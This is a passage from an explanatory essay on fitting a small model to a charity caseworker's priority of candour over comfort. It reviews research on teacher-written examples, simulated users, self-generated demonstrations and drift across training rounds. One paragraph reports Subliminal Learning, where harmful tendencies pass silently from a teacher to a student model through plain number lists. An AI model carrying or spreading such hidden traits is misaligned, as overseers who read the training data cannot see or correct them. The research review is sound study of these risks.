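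This fits Sorensen and colleagues' earlier finding that people's past answers usually predict their judgements better than demographic facts do. *Aplaud* (2026) found that removing user profiles made every method it tested worse, but each profile combined demographic facts with ten of the person's own survey answers, so it isn't clear which part helped.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly a user's own examples override a wrong demographic guess. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more examples, but their method starts from all users rather than a demographic group.

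The formula for updating beliefs from demonstrations gives a rough estimate of how much each letter helps. Suppose a program starts with a 30% probability that the caseworker puts candour first, and a letter like the one about the lost payment is three times as likely to come from someone who does as from someone who doesn't. One such letter raises the probability to 56%, two raise it to 79% and three to 92%. A letter with no bad news is equally likely to come from either kind of person, so 50 of those alone would leave the probability at 30%.

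So the defence holds if the user's examples contain the relevant conflict and the system gives them enough weight. A language model prompted with two of her letters and ten borrowed demographic profiles may not weight them as the formula does. It is safest to remove the profiles as soon as she has a few examples in which candour and comfort conflict.

### Colleagues or people like her

The caseworker can test her colleagues' priorities directly. She takes ten old complaints, none of them about housing, and writes down for each whether she would send the candid or the comforting draft. Four colleagues then do the same without seeing her answers. Helen, whom a demographic search would have picked because she has the same age, sex and education as the caseworker, agrees with her on four complaints. Marek, a man of 60 who left school at 16, agrees with her on nine.

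Someone choosing at random would match nine or more of the ten answers about 1% of the time, and at least one of four such people would do so about 4% of the time. So Marek's agreement is probably not due to chance. He has also answered housing complaints for years. The caseworker reads three of his letters and keeps the two that state the mistake first. She can't check the law in them, so she asks a housing adviser to do it, and she removes the clients' details with Marek's permission.

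Colleagues can agree for reasons other than shared values. The former manager's rule against admitting fault applied to the whole office, so letters from that period may look alike whatever their writers believed. Colleagues might also give the answers they think she wants, especially if she is senior to them. She should therefore read Marek's letters before using them, however well he did on the ten complaints.

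The newest employee can borrow in the same way, starting with letters from whoever agrees with him and replacing them as he writes his own. Demographic matching makes more sense for someone with no colleagues or record, such as a first-time user of a public chatbot, though even then asking a few questions would probably reveal more. Marek's two letters deal with missed deadlines, and neither he nor anyone else at the charity has ever had to answer a complaint about an eviction.

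## Having a stronger model write the examples

Nobody at the charity has answered a complaint about an eviction, but a stronger model could write replies for the caseworker to use as examples. The stronger model is called the teacher, and each reply is a pseudo-demonstration. A teacher can cover any subject and write hundreds of letters in an afternoon, but unless the caseworker tells it what she wants, it will put comfort and candour in whatever order it learned in training.

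Most of the evidence in this section is about style and taste, such as which films someone would like or how technical an explanation should be. Only two side checks, both on PRISM, involve values.

### What an uninstructed teacher writes

A teacher model given only the complaint writes for an average user, which is probably part of why GPT-4, without steering, won only 27.3% of its comparisons in the email study.

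Let $x$ be the complaint, $y$ the reply and $u$ a possible user. The teacher's default is a mixture of the replies it would write for every user it might be helping, weighted by how likely each user is:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(u \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, u)$$

If the teacher model is given a description of the caseworker, it writes letters from a distribution closer to hers, $p(y \mid x, u)$, than to a mixture over different users. The student model then learns to imitate whichever distribution the letters came from.

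Suppose the teacher, without instructions, puts comfort first in 85 of 100 letters, and a filter removes three quarters of those. That leaves 15 candid letters and about 21 comforting ones, so most of the set is still wrong. If her description cuts the comforting letters to 20, the same filter leaves 80 candid letters and 5 comforting ones. It is therefore better to get the instructions right before working on the filter.

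Her letters add the phrasing her description leaves out, but the teacher may copy the wrong part, such as the missed visit. A principle like "never leave a client with a false picture of their case" applies to evictions as well as lost forms, but the teacher has to interpret "false picture" and might list every possible court outcome to avoid giving one. She should give the teacher her description, the letters, and the principle together.

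Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, had a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, answer questions for invented users. With a full description of the user in its prompt, the model beat its ordinary answers in 90.9% of comparisons. With a few of the user's earlier choices between answers instead, it beat them in 63.2%. The test favours the description, because the judge used that same description to work out what each user would like.

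### Producing the letters

The caseworker gives the teacher her description, her principle and three of her letters in which candour and comfort conflict, with the clients' details removed. She adds one of the comforting letters she rejected, labelled as a bad reply.

Next she needs prompts that cover the situations the model will meet, in roughly the right proportions. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) describes a case where the proportions were wrong. The teacher's music data contained as many likes as dislikes, but the right answer in the test was "no" 90% of the time. The trained models said "yes" too often, and the F1 score of one, Qwen3 14B, fell from 0.675 before training to 0.425. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the real likes and invents fewer.) The data had other faults too,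 so the mix explains only part of the fall.

If every eviction letter admitted a mistake, the caseworker's model might learn to admit mistakes the charity hadn't made. So she has the stronger model invent 30 complaints. In ten the charity is at fault, in ten somebody else is, and in ten nobody knows yet. She checks that each prompt states the facts without revealing what to tell the client.

The teacher then writes several replies to each complaint, and these need to differ. Turning up the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, hardly helps. Singh and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 100 questions and measured how similar they were, with higher numbers meaning more alike:

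| Way of varying the answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, low temperature (0.3) | 0.96 |
| One model, high temperature (1.0) | 0.94 |
| One model, answering for different invented people | 0.81 |
| One model, answering from different viewpoints that it listed first | 0.78 |
| Several models, answering from different viewpoints | 0.71 |

They varied the opinions because they wanted invented users who disagreed with each other. The caseworker wants every letter to reflect one person's priorities, so she should vary everything else. She could ask for three candid ways to answer each complaint, such as stating the outcome first, telling events in order or starting with the client's own question. One letter for each way of answering each complaint would give her 90 letters.

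She then filters the letters. A program removes 14 that contain a name, date or promise missing from the case. A model judge compares each letter with a comforting version and picks the more candid one. Following Singh and colleagues, she shows the judge every pair twice, in both orders, and drops the pairs where the verdict changes. This removes 11 more. She also removes nine near-duplicates, and a housing adviser rejects six letters that get the law wrong, which leaves 50.

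Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, used another check that she could adopt. Their teacher model rewrote users' requests to include the users' preferences, and they discarded rewrites that were generic, nearly identical to the original or no better when tested. She could similarly compare each letter with what the teacher writes without her description. If the two are almost the same, the letter adds little about her.

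Finally, she checks the letters. With only 50, she might as well read them all, which takes 25 minutes at half a minute each. A clean sample of 12 isn't very reassuring. If nine of the 50 were letters she would never send, a random dozen would miss all nine about one time in 15. When she finds a bad letter, she should look for the cause. If several letters blame "the system", she needs to add a line to the instructions and generate the set again.

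### One letter to keep and one to reject

One of the invented complaints comes from Tom Cole, who has received an eviction order. According to the case file, the charity promised to send his papers to the court by 3 June but sent them on 9 June, a day after the judge made the order. A housing adviser can ring him on 18 June. A good pseudo-demonstration would pair this prompt with a reply like the following:

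> Ref 5102. Hi Tom, we sent your papers to the court six days late, and the judge made the eviction order before they arrived. That was our mistake, and I'm sorry. We don't know yet whether the order can be changed. Priya, our housing adviser, will ring you on 18 June. Could you please have the order with you when she calls?

And a bad one:

> Ref 5102. Hi Tom, I'm so sorry, this must be a frightening time for you. Court deadlines are tight, and paperwork can easily cross in the post. We're here to support you. Priya, our housing adviser, will ring you on 18 June to go through everything.

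The bad letter has her reference number, short sentences and dated next step, and no wrong names or dates. Its remark about the post is true in general, but here it suggests an explanation the charity knows is false.

A teacher can also overemphasize her priorities. A letter that began "I always put honesty first, Tom, so I'm going to be blunt" would be about her instead of his home. Li and colleagues saw something similar in their trained models. One answer to a question about hazardous incidents mentioned the user's interest in *Barbie* and the Japanese cartoon *Tamako Market*.

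### Profiles from real behaviour

The caseworker wrote her own description, but many users never will. Li and colleagues inferred 826 profiles from a collection of 2 million posts on the social network Bluesky, using up to 100 posts for each profile. A model read each post and noted what it could infer about the writer, then removed duplicates and contradictions and turned the remaining notes into a short biography.

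The teacher, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B, receives a profile and a task. It predicts whether this person would like a certain film, book or news story, or it writes an answer to suit them. Smaller models then trained on 90,000 to 100,000 of these responses. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same models on data from invented profiles, which they got by repeatedly asking a model to make one up. These are the average scores out of 10 for answers to requests for advice, creative ideas and leisure tips:

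| Model | Before training | Trained with invented profiles | Trained with profiles from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.59 | 6.72 | 7.27 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.82 | 7.50 | 7.88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.93 | 7.71 | 7.88 |
| Gemma3 4B | 6.64 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Olmo3 7B | 7.40 | 7.67 | 7.71 |

Profiles from posts came first every time, though sometimes by very little. GPT-OSS-120B was both the teacher and the judge, which may have helped the trained models. Nine graduate students checked 419 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 90% of the time. But like the judge, they were choosing for someone they knew only from a profile, and nobody rated answers to their own questions.

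The profiles from posts may also have beaten the invented profiles largely because the invented ones were crude. In a test on Netflix films with Gemma3 4B, profiles from posts gave an F1 of 0.456 and the crude invented ones gave 0.408. Nemotron-Personas, a public set of invented people designed to match real population statistics, reached 0.452. Pasting in a person's posts without summarising them gave 0.430. With Olmo3 7B, the crude profiles did far worse, at 0.295, but Nemotron-Personas was again within 0.01 of the profiles from posts.

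Profiles from posts brought no benefit on PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they did slightly worse than invented profiles with four of the five models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the format of the test, which made them reduce each biography to categories such as age and birthplace. After this reduction, the teacher gave the same label to 87.2% of the pairs whichever kind of profile it had. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not establish whether a full biography would help a teacher predict someone's moral judgements.

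The profiles also contain guesses. Li and colleagues split 50 of them into 1,288 separate claims and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, look for a post that supported each one. It found support for 88.2% of the claims. The instructions for reading posts allow "reasonable assumptions", and one of their examples labels someone who took 5,252 photos in a night as a photography lover. That person could just as well have been a wedding photographer who no longer enjoyed photography.

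A wrong guess about someone's values can do more damage than a wrong guess about a hobby. If the caseworker has a model draft her profile, she should give it only letters she endorses, ask it to quote the sentence that supports each claim, and cross out anything she doesn't recognise.

### Simulated conversations

People often reveal what they want by correcting an answer. Ma and colleagues built PersonaGym to produce such corrections without real users. It starts with a list of traits, such as seniority, patience, attitude to risk and preferred length of answers, and hides some of them at random. One model plays the user and another plays the assistant. A third adds typos to the user's messages, leaves out details or makes the request contradictory. In one conversation, a simulated user asks for advertising copy about a drying frame, then asks for the first attempt to sound less like an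 ad.

The system labels a request a failure if the simulated user then asks for a change, and a success if the conversation stops there. Human annotators agreed with 89.33% of the labels they checked, but a real user may also stop because she has given up and done the task herself.

PersonaGym produced over 10,000 conversations with about 2,000 invented people. Each conversation cost about 25 cents with GPT-5.2 at early 2026 prices. Mixing traits freely produces varied people, but not always believable ones. For example, one is over 60, a beginner with technology and a first-time user of AI, yet prefers code in Rust, a programming language few beginners choose.

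With this data, Ma and colleagues trained small models to infer a user's profile from past conversations and rewrite the user's next request to suit it. GPT-5.2 wrote the first training examples, each containing a profile and a rewritten request. The small models then improved on these examples through trial and error, using scores from a model judge. In the main comparison, rewriting raised the personalisation score from 5.41 to 7.20 on what appears to be a ten-point scale, while the task-completion score fell from 8.48 to 8.26. Pasting the old conversations into the prompt instead achieved most of the personalisation gain (6.94) but lowered the task-completion score further, to 7.89.

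Ma and colleagues also report a "real-world" test, in which scores rose from 5.49 to between 7.10 and 7.35. In it, 99 paid participants edited the user's side of generated conversations to fit profiles the researchers had given them, so the wording was more human but the preferences weren't the participants' own. The profiles describe how someone likes to work with an assistant and contain almost nothing about moral priorities.

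### From invented users to real ones

FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) is the most direct test of whether training on invented people helps with real ones. It uses preference pairs instead of demonstrations. The model sees a few of a user's choices between pairs of answers, then answers a new question the way that user would prefer.

During training, the program picks an invented user, puts up to eight of their choices in the prompt and holds back another. The loss resembles the one for DPO, with $g$ and $b$ again standing for how much the model in training has raised or lowered the probability of the better and the worse answer. Both probabilities now depend on the user's other choices as well as the question:

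$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\log\frac{g}{b} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, but this loss is lowest when the gap reaches a target. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the target is 5, and training stops widening the gap once $g/b$ reaches about 148. Since different users prefer opposite answers to the same question, the model can reach the target for all of them only by using each user's choices.

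Singh and colleagues generated 1.378 million examples for three tasks: reviewing films and books, explaining things at the right level, and giving general advice. For the advice task, they had a model invent 1,500 people from combinations of age, region and gender. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and several models answered them from different viewpoints. One viewpoint on learning to cook, for instance, was to watch videos, and another was to take a class.

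The first descriptions of these people were too vague to produce consistent choices. If a description didn't mention diet, the person might prefer a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. To fix this, GPT-4o went through a set of pairs for each person. When the description didn't settle a choice, it picked an answer at random and added a line to the description that would justify it. The labels went from being about as predictable as a choice that goes the same way two times in three to about as predictable as one that goes the same way 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues also compared users with each other, and regenerated the data if their preferences differed too much for the model to apply what it learned from one user to another.

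In a further version, the model writes a description of the user before it answers. It learns to do this from pairs of descriptions in which the better one is closer to the truth. These are results for the advice task, with new users and new questions:

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | 62.8% |
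| Preference training that ignores who the user is | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a description first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true description | 90.9% |

FSPO's win rate averaged 87% across all three tasks. On the advice task, it was 65.7% with one choice from the user and 72.1% with four. The 1,500 users in that task were synthetic, though one sentence in the paper calls them real. GPT-4o was the judge throughout, and it had also helped write the synthetic users it was judging for.

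When the model first wrote a description of the user, it did almost as well as when it was told the truth about them, but the descriptions could be wrong. One invented user is a 53-year-old travel writer who loves spontaneous adventures and values long-term financial security. The model described a nature lover who cares more about human connection than material wealth, and suggested volunteering in a community garden. Singh and colleagues consider this a good match, but the description leaves out financial security and nearly contradicts it, which the user would notice if they could read it.

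The human study of FSPO had 50 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant chose between two answers to each of nine questions, then compared answers to 11 new questions. The researchers matched the answers for length and layout. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the dataset 72.3% of the time, for an overall rate of about 70%. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the significance test treats each person's 11 choices as independent.

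The study doesn't show how much of this came from personalisation. In the table above, preference training that ignored the user won 72.4%, which is 22.4 points above an even split and more than half of FSPO's gain. The human study left that method out, so people may have preferred FSPO's answers partly because they were better for anybody. The study could have settled this by giving the model another participant's nine choices and checking whether people still preferred its answers.

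The questions were about things like hobbies and weekend plans. Singh and colleagues deliberately left values out of their main experiments because they worried about reinforcing users' biases. In a separate check on PRISM, FSPO predicted which answer people preferred with 82.8% accuracy, against 61.7% for training on everyone's preferences together. FSPO's score is far above the 65.2% that Cai and colleagues reported on the same collection, so the two tests probably weren't alike. Singh and colleagues also don't make clear whether they trained FSPO on invented preferences or on PRISM's own for this check. The result is evidence of transfer from invented people only if they used invented preferences.

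In the second row of the table, which is the most relevant to teacher-written demonstrations, fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did no better than putting the user's choices in the prompt. If the same is true of letters, the caseworker should keep both the good and the bad reply to Tom Cole, because together they form a preference pair.

Singh and colleagues' recipe for the data carries over better. The prompts and answers should vary widely, while one person's priorities stay the same throughout. But the system shouldn't copy the random choices, which did no harm there because an invented person has no existing preferences to contradict. If a real user's description doesn't say what to do when a client has asked not to hear bad news by letter, the system should ask her.

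### Simulated people are too alike

A teacher that invents users tends to invent the same ones repeatedly. Li and colleagues compared the variety of birth countries in three sets of profiles. If their figures are in bits, the crude invented profiles were about as varied as a group spread evenly over two countries, the profiles from posts as one spread over about 12, and PRISM's real participants as one spread over about 20. The invented profiles were also much less varied in age, employment and education, though not in ethnicity.

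Invented people can also misrepresent their groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They argue that the problem comes from how models learn. Online text rarely includes its author's identity, so a model asked to speak as a member of a group may draw on what outsiders have written about that group. Training also rewards the most likely answer, so the model underplays differences within the group.

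Singh and colleagues argue that their random choices push invented people away from stereotypes. This may be true, but they support it with only a few sample descriptions, and people with varied hobbies could still hold similar values.

The caseworker runs the same risk if she asks the teacher to write "as a caseworker in her forties at a small charity", because it may imitate the endlessly reassuring caseworkers of television drama. She should describe how she handles bad news and leave out her age and sex.

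### What a student inherits

A model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn their style without gaining the stronger model's knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers, and the models learned to sound confident and well organised. People rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover well.

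Those models date from 2023, and today's small models start with much more knowledge, but the problem still matters for housing law. A small model trained on 50 correct eviction letters would learn the style of such letters, but might state a wrong deadline for a different kind of tenancy just as confidently. Its prompt needs to include the relevant law from a reliable document.

Some inherited traits are easy to see. Singh and colleagues found bits of Chinese in their English dataset, left by the Qwen models that had written some of the answers. Other traits may be invisible. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained only on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers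 with bad associations.

This happened only when teacher and student started from the same base model, or from very closely related ones. Training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can pass on other traits too. The caseworker can't detect these traits by reading the letters, but she can choose a teacher from a different family than the charity's own small model. Singh and colleagues included Llama 3.2 3B, the model they trained, among the models that wrote examples, but they didn't look for hidden traits.

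### Newer teachers and their terms

The newest teacher in these experiments was GPT-5.2, from 2025, and FSPO relied mainly on GPT-4o and open models from 2024. A stronger teacher will probably make fewer legal mistakes and follow her description more closely. But greater ability doesn't bring its defaults closer to her priorities, and more fluent letters may make a misplaced priority harder to spot. She can easily test a new teacher by having it answer her six held-out complaints with the same instructions and comparing its replies with the ones she sent.

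OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to develop competing models, and open models have their own licences. A charity should check the terms before training, even if its small letter-drafting model hardly competes with OpenAI, because the wording differs between providers and changes over time. As with web pages, it should record where each letter came from and on what terms. If the terms or the cost rule out an outside teacher, the charity's own model can try to write the letters.

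## Growing a small set of examples with the model itself

The charity may also rule out an outside teacher to protect its clients' privacy. The small model on the charity's own computers would then have to write the examples. Researchers have tested this approach on problems with right answers, widely shared norms, and invented personality traits. None of the experiments in this section fitted a model to one person's values.

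### Starting with no examples

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-ICL*, had a model write demonstrations without seed examples. Suppose the model has to choose a film for someone who liked four others. It first reads the question and invents three more like it, following a prompt that asks for "new", "diverse" and "creative" ones. It then answers each invented question without examples. The three questions and their answers go into the prompt before the original question.

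The method was tested on 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that models of the time found difficult. With text-davinci-003, the invented examples raised average accuracy from 50.8% to 53.9% and improved 18 of the 23 tasks. When the model also reasoned step by step, they raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.5%, the same as with three real examples. But the real examples don't seem to have included any reasoning, so it is fairer to compare them with the 53.9% result. By that comparison, the invented examples produced two thirds of the gain that real ones did.

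Results varied widely by task. Scores rose by 11.6 points on film recommendation but fell by 22 points on a task about the timing of events, where real examples hurt almost as much. On two other models, the average gain was only about one point.

Newer results are less favourable to reusing such examples. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, tested five models on two sets of maths problems. When a model invented and solved a similar problem before answering the real one, all in response to a single prompt, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 9.1 points. When the same invented problem and solution were put into a fresh prompt as an example, as in Self-ICL, results ranged from a 0.7-point drop to a 4.2-point gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from inventing the problem, which a model doesn't do when it is given a stored example.

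### Why right answers are easier than values

A model can partly check its own answers to factual questions. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Gemma 4 E2B, only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model wrote questions with reasoning and answers, and kept a question only if it reached the same answer when it solved the question again from scratch and when it solved a reworded version. It also dropped questions it already got right every time. Training then used a form of self-distillation in which the model's own reasoning replaced the user's follow-up that Kleine Buening and colleagues had used. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose by 10.2 points.

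This check works because right answers agree, while wrong ones tend to vary. Applied to letters, it would favor whichever choice the model usually makes. Suppose the charity's model puts comfort first 85% of the time, so that 1,000 letters include 850 comforting ones and 150 candid ones. A letter passes if two fresh attempts both make the same choice as the original. About 614 comforting letters pass ($850 \times 0.85^2$), but only about three candid ones ($150 \times 0.15^2$). The filter raises the share of comforting letters from 85% to over 99%.

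### How ISARA works

Seed examples add information from outside the model. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced ISARA (Iterative Self-Alignment with Retrieval-Augmented in-context learning) in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*. The method needs fewer than 100 seeds and no written instructions. They used 64 seeds for each subject.

Each round begins by generating new questions. The program picks eight pairs, formats them as short conversations, and adds a marker that opens another user turn. The model then writes a question. In the first round, all eight pairs are seeds. In later rounds, the prompt includes one generated pair from each earlier round, and seeds fill the remaining places. At least half the examples in every prompt are seeds.

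The model then answers its question. An embedding search finds the earlier questions closest to the new one, and these go into the prompt with their answers. Guo and colleagues suggest an OpenAI embedding model for the search, but a charity with private letters would need one that runs locally.

After 512 attempts, a filter removes questions that have appeared before, answers that only repeat the question, and pairs in which either part has fewer than five words. It also removes a question if its ROUGE-L score against an example in its prompt is 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. "You said my visit was on Monday" and "You said my visit was on Friday" share six of their seven words and score 0.86, so the filter would remove the second question if the first was an example in its prompt. The filter does not check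 the quality of the answers.

Next comes fine-tuning on the surviving pairs, $D_k$, together with the seeds, $D_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(D_k) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(D_0)$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is an average loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the demonstrated responses. Guo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so the 64 seeds together count as much as all the new pairs. If 256 new pairs are kept, each seed counts four times as much as a new pair.

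The fine-tuned model writes the next round's examples. The program stops when fewer than 30% of a round's pairs pass the filter (153 or fewer out of 512), or after a maximum number of rounds. With eight examples in each prompt, the maximum is four rounds.

### What ISARA achieved

The safety test used questions that invite discrimination, hate speech or unethical behaviour, with 250 in each category. A classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not. The table gives the average share of harmful answers. "Retrieval alone" means the original model with the closest seeds in its prompt.

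| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on the seeds | Retrieval alone | ISARA, round 1 | ISARA, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 29.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% | 34.9% | 22.1% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 34.8% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 21.9% | 18.5% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 26.9% | 22.1% | 11.7% | 17.7% | 10.8% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 31.9% | 22.2% | 9.3% | 13.9% | 9.2% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 27.1% | 11.3% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 5.6% |

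After one round, ISARA was worse than retrieval alone on every model. The second round improved every result, and the gain over the original model was largest for the largest OPT model. The improvement didn't come just from having more pairs, because two rounds of 512 attempts beat one round of 1,024 by 5.6% to 12.8% on LLaMA and by 9.2% to 12.0% on the largest OPT model.

ISARA's advantage over retrieval alone is less clear. ISARA did much better on LLaMA and the smallest OPT model, but worse on the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the largest OPT model, the two methods differed by 0.1 points, which is less than one answer in 750.

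Guo and colleagues tested truthfulness with questions that tempt people to repeat a common misconception, such as which blood type makes the best chief executives. The score was an answer's similarity to the nearest true answer minus its similarity to the nearest false one. ISARA raised LLaMA's score from −7.56 to +3.82, but retrieval alone reached +5.21. For the largest OPT model, ISARA raised the score from −7.82 to −5.88, while retrieval alone reached +1.83.

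On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred ISARA's answers to those from retrieval alone and from fine-tuning on the seed examples. But one sample answer, about the camerawork in *Dead Poets Society*, describes scenes that aren't in the film. In a sample from the safety test, OPT repeated a sentence about everyone's "unique set of experiences" until it ran out of space. The repetition is harmless, so a harm classifier would not be expected to penalize it.

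The safety results concern values, but ones that appear often in a model's training text. Training on one kind of harm also reduced the others, which suggests that the seeds brought out a general disapproval of harm that the model could already express. Her ranking of candour above comfort is less common, so the same number of seeds may have less effect. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and had no chat training, so a current chat model would give far fewer harmful answers to begin with.

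### How errors build up

An evasive letter from the first round can become an example in the second, and the letters that copy it can become examples in the third. This gradual build-up of errors is called drift, and repetition makes it worse. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tracked what happened after a model's wrong answers to problems with 19-digit numbers entered its training data. With more rounds, the model got fewer of those problems right because it was memorising its mistakes.

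Keeping seeds in every prompt limits drift. Suppose all of the seeds are candid, and the model slips into comforting on its own 10% of the time. Otherwise it copies the priority of one example picked at random from its prompt. Let $b$ be the 10%, $s$ the share of examples that are seeds, and $e_k$ the share of comforting letters in round $k$:

$$e_{k+1} = b + (1-b)(1-s)\,e_k$$

| Round | Comforting letters, no seeds after round 1 | Comforting letters, half the examples seeds |
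|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 34% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |

Without seeds, the share of evasive letters climbs towards 100%, but with half the places reserved for seeds it never passes 18.2%. ISARA uses more seeds than that in the early rounds, which would give about 14% in round four. The calculation leaves out fine-tuning, which would probably raise the 10% error rate that the model has on its own, as evasive letters entered the training data. ISARA also trains on the seeds in every round, which guards against this. But seeds can't bring the error below the model's own 10%, so somebody still has to read the letters.

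Drift can occur without training. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models, with each model working from the previous one's output, and found that small biases could add up. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B got steadily less accurate as it refined its own earlier attempts, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts improved its accuracy. Writing each letter from the seeds is therefore safer for the caseworker's model than repeatedly revising its last one.

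### What happened over many rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest tests to the caseworker's problem in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on small sets of seed examples with a trait such as sycophancy, cynicism or superstitious optimism. For each new generation, they started again from the original model and trained it on the previous generation's replies to requests for advice, without the seed examples.

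The traits mostly persisted or faded. Superstitious optimism grew in one setup with 24 seeds, but with 26 seeds it had almost vanished by the sixth round. None of ten reruns of the 24-seed setup with different random choices reproduced the growth. A mystical tone stayed at about the same level with 250 or 1,000 generated examples per round. This suggests the caseworker's main risk is losing her candour over the rounds, particularly if each round is small.

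Preference training was the exception. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its own latest replies to the original model's, traits often grew until they were extreme. A model trained this way on the caseworker's letters could go from candid to brutal. Restarting from the original model in each round removed almost all of this growth. The tests used only 12 questions per trait, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

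Repeated self-training can also damage the model's writing. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, retrained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own continuations of Wikipedia text. Five drifted slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three rounds. One of those three eventually produced loops of brackets and punctuation, yet a measure of its diversity stayed near the maximum because the nonsense differed from sample to sample.

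Liu and Han also traced a much faster collapse to a software setting. If every request in a batch starts its random choices from the same number, and each round reuses it, the same phrases keep winning. In one model, the share of four-word phrases that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. Giving each request its own number prevented this. (Programmers also call that number a seed, but it has nothing to do with seed examples.)

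On tasks with right answers, progress often stops. In *Better, Faster* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with two established self-training methods over five rounds improved on medical questions and then got worse. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for models that reward themselves by majority vote, in which sudden collapse followed early gains.

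More encouragingly, *SeRL* (2025) generated maths problems from limited seed data for three rounds, and a model judge rated the results about as highly as the seeds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that repeated rounds reduce the influence of a badly aligned starting model. But in that theory the model learns from its own judgement of what is good. If that judgement favours comfort, more rounds could move the model further from the caseworker's judgement.

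### What two seeds can support

ISARA puts eight examples in each prompt, which allows over four billion different selections from 64 seeds. The caseworker has only two letters, so her first-round prompts would be almost identical, differing only in the order of the letters. Most of the new complaints would probably be about missed appointments. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes the extreme case in maths, where a dataset grown from one problem contains only variants of it. Models trained on more diverse synthetic problems tended to do better.

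The fine-tuning formula also causes problems. With $\gamma$ at 1, two seeds together would count as much as 100 new letters, so each seed would have the weight of 50 letters. The model might memorise the seeds. Lowering $\gamma$ would reduce that risk but weaken the protection against drift.

More fundamentally, generated letters, like randomly chosen answers, add no evidence about her priorities $R$, because they depend on her only through the two seeds:

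$$P(R \mid \text{seeds, generated letters}) = P(R \mid \text{seeds})$$

The letters may still help a small model act on what the seeds show, such as her reference numbers, short sentences and way of admitting a missed appointment. If the seeds don't show what she would do when a client is too ill to hear bad news, the model will fill the gap with its own defaults, and 500 letters will repeat them.

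New evidence comes from her judgments of the letters. She could list 12 situations herself, including a leaked address and a client in hospital, and have the model write one complaint and reply for each, instead of running ISARA unattended. A model without chat training may write more varied complaints. In *BARE* (2025), a small model solved 22.5% of a set of maths problems after training on problems written by such a model, compared with 17.8% after training on problems written by that model's chat-tuned version. BARE then has a chat-tuned model tidy up the untuned model's drafts.

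Suppose she approves four of the 12 replies unchanged, corrects five and rejects three. The nine approved or corrected replies are now genuine demonstrations, and with her two letters they make 11 seeds for the next round. She can keep the three rejects as labelled bad examples, as Cho and colleagues did with failed attempts. One or two rounds that she reviews would teach the model more about her than ten that she never reads. The 35 letters from her outbox would be an even better start, if she is allowed to use them.

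Her approval is less reliable on housing law. She might approve several letters because they all put the mistake first, even though they all give the same wrong deadline.

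## Training or prompting the model with substitute examples

By now the caseworker could have 38 replies that she wrote or approved: the two she started with, 35 from her outbox and the one to Mrs Ahmed. Suppose she also has Marek's two letters and the teacher's 50 letters about evictions, which she has only skimmed. She can put some of these in a model's prompt, fine-tune a model on them, build preference pairs from them, or have a program infer a reward from them.

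Most of the evidence on the choice between training and prompting concerns general answer quality or tasks with right answers. One set of experiments concerns values, but they are the values of broad traditions rather than of one person.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

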